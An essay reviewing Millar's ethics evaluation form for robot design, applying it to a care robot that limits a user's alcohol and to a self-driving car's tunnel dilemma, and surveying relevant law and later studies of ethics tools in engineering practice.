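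Some of the form's cross-references are wrong as well. Part 11 refers to part 8 for the four design responses, which are in part 10. In part 12, Millar cites 7.b for the paternalism entry, which is 7.c, and 10.a for the designers' liability, which is 6.a. These errors are easy to correct, but a team working through the form would probably have noticed them, so it seems to be an untested draft. Millar calls the form a sketch and says it needs validation in the design room.

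### A poll about a similar robot

The Open Roboethics initiative had already asked the public about a case much like Mia's. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) describes Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who can no longer fetch things or cook for herself. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she tells her care robot to bring her a drink. In a second case, Jack, who is severely obese and has had a stroke, asks his robot for junk food.

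The poll drew 325 responses. In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents said the robot should comply at least some of the time if the patient owned it. Fewer than half said so if someone else owned it. Almost half of those who thought the robot should always obey a patient who owned it thought it should never obey one who didn't. Yet when the initiative asked directly whether ownership should matter, people were evenly split.

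The initiative had seen similar reasoning about cars. According to Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015), people who wanted a car to put its passengers first had explained, "I bought the car. It should protect me."

Mia rents C-bot, so her case falls somewhere between the poll's two versions. Millar's form has no field for ownership, and it would be worth adding one, even if ownership should not decide the matter. Mia's frustration and her risk of withdrawal are the same whoever owns the robot. But a hospital or insurer that paid for it might expect to control the settings, and the designers should find out whether it does before they promise her a choice.

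The poll supports Millar's verdict less than it seems. A robot that brings drinks up to a limit is complying some of the time, so many of those respondents might have accepted C-bot as its makers designed it. The respondents were also volunteers on a robotics website. Some of the comments Robohub quotes are more useful to a designer than the percentages. One person wanted the patient and doctor to "go through the programming together", which is response (c). Another suggested that the robot refuse once or twice and then obey, which is not among the four responses.

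### Filling in the form for the tunnel problem

Millar completed the form only for C-bot. The entries below, for Sarah's self-driving car, are a separate exercise and not his work.

Parts 1 and 2 stay the same. Part 3 describes the car, and part 4 contains Sarah's story, including that she has no time to take control. The feature in part 5 is the logic that determines whether the car stays in its lane or steers out of it when it cannot stop in time. In part 6, the designers worry about liability for either death, and about buyers who would refuse a car that might kill them.

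The difficulty starts in part 7. Sarah may have wanted to save the child, but the car decided for her, and now she has to live with the child's death. The benefit is that she is alive. The child has lost far more than Sarah, but this field covers only harms to the user.

The child therefore appears in part 8, as a stakeholder with a reason to limit Sarah's choice. Millar's form lists Mia's healthcare team in the same field because the team has views about her drinking. Asking in part 7 about harms to every moral user would correct this.

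Part 9 again has a large effect on the result. If the car is like a relative acting as Sarah's proxy, it should do what she would have wanted, which points to (c) or (d). If it is like a hired driver, Sarah can choose the destination but cannot tell the driver whom to run over, which points to (a) or (b). A team that followed Millar's reasoning about C-bot would probably favour the proxy, and so offer Sarah a setting, since the car is hers and the decision may kill her.

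In part 11, Sarah's car has much more serious technical limits than C-bot. Hölzer (2025) gives an engineer's view in an *Enter Technico* review of a book on regulating these dilemmas. He writes that current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age or always count the people in front of them. Children are harder to detect because they are small. Sarah's car might therefore fail to detect that a child was lying in the road.

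In Millar's story the outcomes are certain, but a real car would have only estimates. Hölzer points out that swerving adds uncertainty because other people may react unpredictably, and a car that leaves the road could lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. He concludes that cars should brake by default in such cases, rather than swerve, until they can manage these uncertainties.

Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the review as a doctoral student and says the views are his own. His argument is a good reason not to promise Sarah that a setting will save a child. The moral question remains, because a rule to brake and stay in the lane still affects who bears the risk. He accepts a similar point about safety in general, warning that a system that reduces crashes overall could still shift harm from people in cars to people outside them.

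### Whether the law leaves room for a setting

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems that can ask a human to take over. Hölzer explains that a car using such a system may swerve only if doing so is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users, does not cause a collision with anyone else, and does not force another vehicle to brake harder than it can manage. Hölzer notes that a request to take over is useless moments before a crash, so the car has to decide. Driving Sarah into a wall would seem to fail the first condition, even if she had chosen that setting.

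Under the European Union's technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles, the protection of people outside the vehicle must not be "subordinated" to the protection of those inside. This rules out a setting that always puts Sarah first. When the system must choose between risks to different people's lives, it must also not weigh them by personal characteristics. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated valet parking in March 2026 but left these two rules unchanged.

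Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving has a similar ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics. The official explanation of the bill, published by the German parliament, gives age, sex and physical or mental constitution as examples. Sarah therefore could not choose to swerve for a child but not for an adult. The act also gives human life priority over other interests, so the animal lover in Millar's column could not choose to die for a deer.

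Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, point out that the act does not define "personal characteristics" or make clear whether a car may treat people differently if they break traffic rules. This matters in the tunnel problem because the child ran into the road. In a study by Bigman and Gray that Hölzer cites, 53.1% of participants preferred to spare people who were obeying the rules, even when they could choose to treat everyone equally. Kriebitz and colleagues want public authorities, not companies, to settle such questions.

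They also observe that the German act is mainly about corporate and public use. One of the Bundestag's examples is an autonomous shuttle bus, and it is hard to see how one passenger could choose the crash settings for everyone on board. The same problem would arise in a private car if Sarah had a passenger.

International rules may make it harder for manufacturers to offer individual settings for how a car behaves in a crash. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum has adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, including a shared method for validating vehicles. Manufacturers would presumably have to show that every setting they offered was safe.

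The German and EU provisions on unavoidable harm do not cover user settings, so they do not expressly forbid (c) or (d), but they exclude most of the choices a buyer might want. Sarah could perhaps still set a fully automated car to swerve for any person in the road, whatever the danger to herself, though even this is doubtful because the EU also requires the system to minimise risks to both occupants and other road users. Response (b) fits the current rules better. Under it, lawmakers and manufacturers would decide how the car behaves, and Sarah would learn what it would do before she got in.

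## Later methods and the evidence that such tools help

Millar ends *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making in Robots* by calling for roboticists and ethicists to work together on validating the requirements and the form.

Millar also answers the objection he hears most often, which is that the process is onerous and companies could let the market decide which robots succeed instead of paying for a complicated evaluation. He replies that robots raise new ethical questions because they make decisions for people, and that designers have to respond to those questions. He adds that a sound method should lead to robots that people accept into their lives, and that good tools can limit the cost and confusion of an evaluation even if they add some complexity.

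Markets might deal with C-bot, since annoyed customers can stop renting it. They would do much less for Jane, who can't easily return her defibrillator, and nothing for a child in the road who never bought the car. So Millar's first reply is sound. In his second, he makes a prediction about costs and results but gives no evidence for it.

Evidence that such forms help would matter even more if regulators relied on them. Millar suggests that, besides being used in audits, a form could reveal a troubling automated decision and so prompt a new policy in a hospital, an engineering firm or a government. An auditor could check that C-bot's makers had considered Mia and given their reasons. But two careful teams can reach different verdicts with the form, so a completed form would not prove that the design was acceptable.

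*A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles* (Millar, Paz and colleagues, 2020) describes how the United States briefly tried to make ethics part of its oversight of self-driving cars. In the first federal policy on these vehicles, from the autumn of 2016, the road safety agency asked manufacturers for a voluntary letter explaining how they had met fifteen design requirements. One was to address "ethical considerations", meaning conflicts among values. Some manufacturers and engineering organisations supported this in principle but said it was unclear how to do it. The agency dropped the requirement a year later, though some state transport departments and consumer groups wanted it back.

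### From a form to a workshop

Millar developed the 2020 framework with three colleagues at Stanford University and one at Apple. They think value-sensitive design and mediation analysis need additional tools, and they say they know of no studies of engineers using such methods. Millar would presumably have known about a trial of his own form, so it was probably still untested four years after he published it.

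The framework is a series of short group exercises based on value-sensitive design. Millar and colleagues found that method too open-ended for engineers, who value efficiency, reliability and consistency, so they added a fixed procedure that requires little knowledge of ethics. The workshop takes four hours. It answers the complaint that evaluations are onerous more practically than Millar did in 2016.

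The worked example is a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The speed limit is 25 miles per hour, the car is 100 feet away, and there is a 20% chance that a pedestrian waiting at the edge will step out. A car travelling at the limit would reach the crossing in under three seconds. Participants receive the California law on crossings and graphs of stopping distances and injuries, and have to decide what the car should do. They discuss this for 15 minutes before learning about the framework, then work through five steps:

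1. They list everyone the design affects, directly or indirectly, aiming for at least 20 stakeholders.
2. They choose three to five stakeholders and write down their goals, such as getting home, and their values, such as mobility.
3. They describe up to four conflicts between values and explain why each arises.
4. They try to resolve one conflict by dissolving it, finding a compromise or making a trade-off.
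5. They sketch possible solutions and present one to the other groups.

At the crossing, the pedestrian and the car's passenger both value mobility, but one has to wait for the other. A footbridge would remove the conflict because neither would have to wait. In a compromise, each gets part of what they want, while in a trade-off one gives way to the other.

This exercise is broader than the 2016 form, and a group working on the tunnel problem would probably list the child in the first step. The crossing is also more realistic than the tunnel because engineers have to work with a probability.

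However, none of the five steps covers Millar's original question of who has the right to decide. A group working on C-bot might write that Mia's freedom at home conflicts with her recovery, favour recovery, and keep the alcohol limit without considering whether the choice was hers. The group could fix this by adding a step to consider whether the person who loses from a trade-off should have been the one to make it.

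Millar and colleagues developed the framework through seven workshops, five of them at a large technology firm. They then ran a study consisting of one workshop with 16 people, mostly engineers, from companies affiliated with Stanford's automotive research centre. Afterwards they interviewed the participants as a group and looked for recurring themes.

The participants were enthusiastic, and several thought they could use at least parts of the framework at work. They listed many more stakeholders than before the exercises, when some groups had mentioned only the pedestrian and the car's occupant. This was to be expected, because the researchers had told them to aim for 20. Participants found values harder to identify than stakeholders, and they complained that they had no logical way to decide which stakeholders to focus on.

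The researchers left that choice open so that groups would not simply pick the obvious people. They also suggest that making uncomfortable decisions is good practice for engineers. But like the 2016 requirements, the framework has no rule for deciding whose needs come first.

Millar and colleagues conclude that engineers could easily take the framework back to their workplaces, but did not check whether any did. They also had no comparison group that spent the same time discussing the crossing without the framework. They ran the workshop themselves, so participants were giving their opinions to the people who had designed it.

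### Treating ethical problems as failures

Also in 2020, Millar wrote a chapter on "social failure modes" for an Oxford handbook on the ethics of AI. He argues that a product can break because of a social defect its designers overlooked, just as it can from a mechanical or electrical one. He calls the result a social failure and its cause a social failure mode. Engineers who understood these causes could look for them during design or after release, and make social failures rarer or less severe. On this view, C-bot could count as broken when it refuses Mia a drink, even though its software works as its makers intended.

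Engineers already have methods for anticipating technical failures. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues asked practitioners whether two of these methods could also cover social and ethical risks.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) breaks a product or process into its functions or steps. For each one, a team lists possible failures and their effects and causes. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood, and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to get a "risk priority number". It deals with the highest numbers first. Rismani and colleagues describe the third score as rising when detection is more likely, but it has to rise when detection is less likely for a high number to mean a high risk.

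FMEA could help a team match its scrutiny to the possible harm, as Millar wants, but multiplying scores can distort the result. In an invented example, a team scores C-bot's refusals 5 for severity, 9 for likelihood and 4 for detection, which gives 180. It scores an unwanted shock to a dying patient 10, 3 and 4, which gives 120. The team would then deal with C-bot first, although Millar thinks Jane's case needs the most scrutiny. Someone would also have to decide how to score the severity of Mia's distress.

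System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the stakeholders, their values and the losses they could suffer. The team then maps which parts of the system control others and what feedback they receive. It looks for control actions that would be unsafe if done wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all, and works out how each of these failures could happen.

For C-bot, the losses could include another fall and Mia losing control over her life at home. The map might show that the robot counts her drinks but ignores signs of withdrawal, even though it already assesses her health. It might also show that Mia has no way to reach the people who set the limit. Millar's form has no step for tracing such connections.

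In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people, only two of them engineers, who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviewer introduced FMEA and STPA in about five minutes each and discussed each for another ten. Participants agreed that both methods would bring useful structure to their work. But they thought FMEA gave too little attention to how people interact with a system, and some worried that STPA would oversimplify social life. One researcher said it was often impossible to know whether an ethical risk was 10% or 90% likely, which would make FMEA's scores hard to assign.

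Participants saw their companies as another obstacle. Product teams have incentives to launch quickly, and ethical review can look like a delay. One product manager thought the methods were so far from the engineering culture that companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person". Others said the people who assess a system may have no power to change it. Millar's promise of better products in the long run would give little incentive to a manager who is judged on the next launch.

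Nobody in the study applied either method to a real product, so these are first impressions. Rismani and colleagues also cite an earlier interview study, with only eight participants, which concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. They accept that neither FMEA nor STPA can settle whether a technology is good for society. A team might make a gender classification system slightly safer without asking whether a machine should classify people by gender, and a team could make C-bot's alcohol limit more accurate without asking who should set it.

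### Trials of similar tools

Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, tested a tool much more like Millar's form, a website called the HRI Value Compass. Researchers designing a robot describe who will use it, where and why, then answer questions on 26 topics under eight values and receive an overview of their answers. The topics include independence, control and manipulation, so the tool might well draw attention to C-bot's alcohol limit. But it covers only the first of Millar's two tasks, finding the ethical issues, and leaves researchers to decide which designs are acceptable.

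Abbo and colleagues recruited 46 people with experience in human-robot interaction to analyse two fictional scenarios each. Only 20 finished, 16 of them students, and they took 70 minutes on average. On five-point scales, they gave an average of 4.10 to the statement that the tool made them think about parts of the scenarios they had not considered, and 4.05 to a similar statement about values. They gave only 2.90 to the statement that they would use the tool in future studies. They rated its usability as about average for digital tools and its mental demand as almost 70 out of 100.

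So people can find an ethics tool useful and still be reluctant to use it, which gives some support to the objection that such tools are onerous. Interest may be even lower than the results suggest, because the 26 people who did not finish may have liked the tool less. Abbo and colleagues also recruited through professional contacts, which they acknowledge could have made the results too positive. Nobody analysed the scenarios without the tool, so it is unclear how much participants would have noticed in 70 minutes unaided.

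There is even less evidence from the self-driving car industry. For *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025), Hladikova, Wang and Martinho built a website that arranges existing ethics tools by stage of software development, with a section on autonomous vehicles. In January 2024 they emailed a survey about it to 40 companies and received nine responses. All nine found the tool relatable, but they split three to three on adopting it.

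The respondents wanted more examples, step-by-step instructions and a way to tell critical steps from optional ones. Millar's form does well on the first request because it comes with Mia's case filled in. The last request is close to his idea of a proportional approach and suggests that practitioners see the need for one. But nine responses are weak evidence about the industry as a whole, especially as people who cared about ethics were probably more likely to reply.

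### What research on AI companies adds

Much more research covers ethics work in AI companies generally. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, that involved industry practitioners. Many participants in the earlier studies had never heard of the ethics tools researchers showed them, but many in the more recent ones were already using such tools and adapting them to their own work. In a 2024 study, for example, data scientists and product managers customised the items on fairness checklists.

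People may use the tools more widely without using them well. According to more than 120 of the papers, even practitioners responsible for this work often lack the expertise to do it effectively. In one 2023 study, many practitioners applied every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then tried to use the results to justify their models. A team could similarly misuse Millar's form by trying several human models in part 9 and keeping the one that supported its existing design. Some practitioners also worry that documentation will become a compliance exercise, which could happen to Millar's form if companies completed it mainly for auditors.

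Deng and colleagues found that companies increasingly involve users, but usually after finalising the main features. At that stage, Mia could complain about C-bot's limit but would have little say in whether the robot had one. Involving her earlier matters because designers and users often have different priorities. One study in the review compared AI practitioners with a representative sample of the US population and found that the public generally gave more weight to transparency, accountability and privacy. This comparison is better evidence of a gap between designers and users than the robotics poll Millar cites, although it does not show who should make the decisions.

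The review contains much less evidence about whether ethics tools improve products. Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, while only two reported controlled experiments. Interviews, surveys and workshops mostly record what practitioners say about their work. Researchers can use interviews to learn why a team ignored a checklist, but not to establish whether the finished product harmed fewer people. Deng and colleagues excluded papers that evaluated tools without human participants, so there may be relevant technical evidence elsewhere.

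A controlled test of Millar's form would be fairly easy to set up. A researcher could give several design teams the same description of a care robot that limits its user's alcohol. Half the teams would use the form, and the others would spend the same time in ordinary discussion. The researcher could then count how many teams in each group noticed that the limit restricted the user's autonomy.

The designs they produced would be harder to judge, because a hard case has no right answer to compare them with. But the researcher could show the designs to people who might rent such a robot, and find out whether they understood the limit and knew how to change it. That would test two of Millar's conditions for informed consent without requiring anyone to agree on how much Mia should drink.
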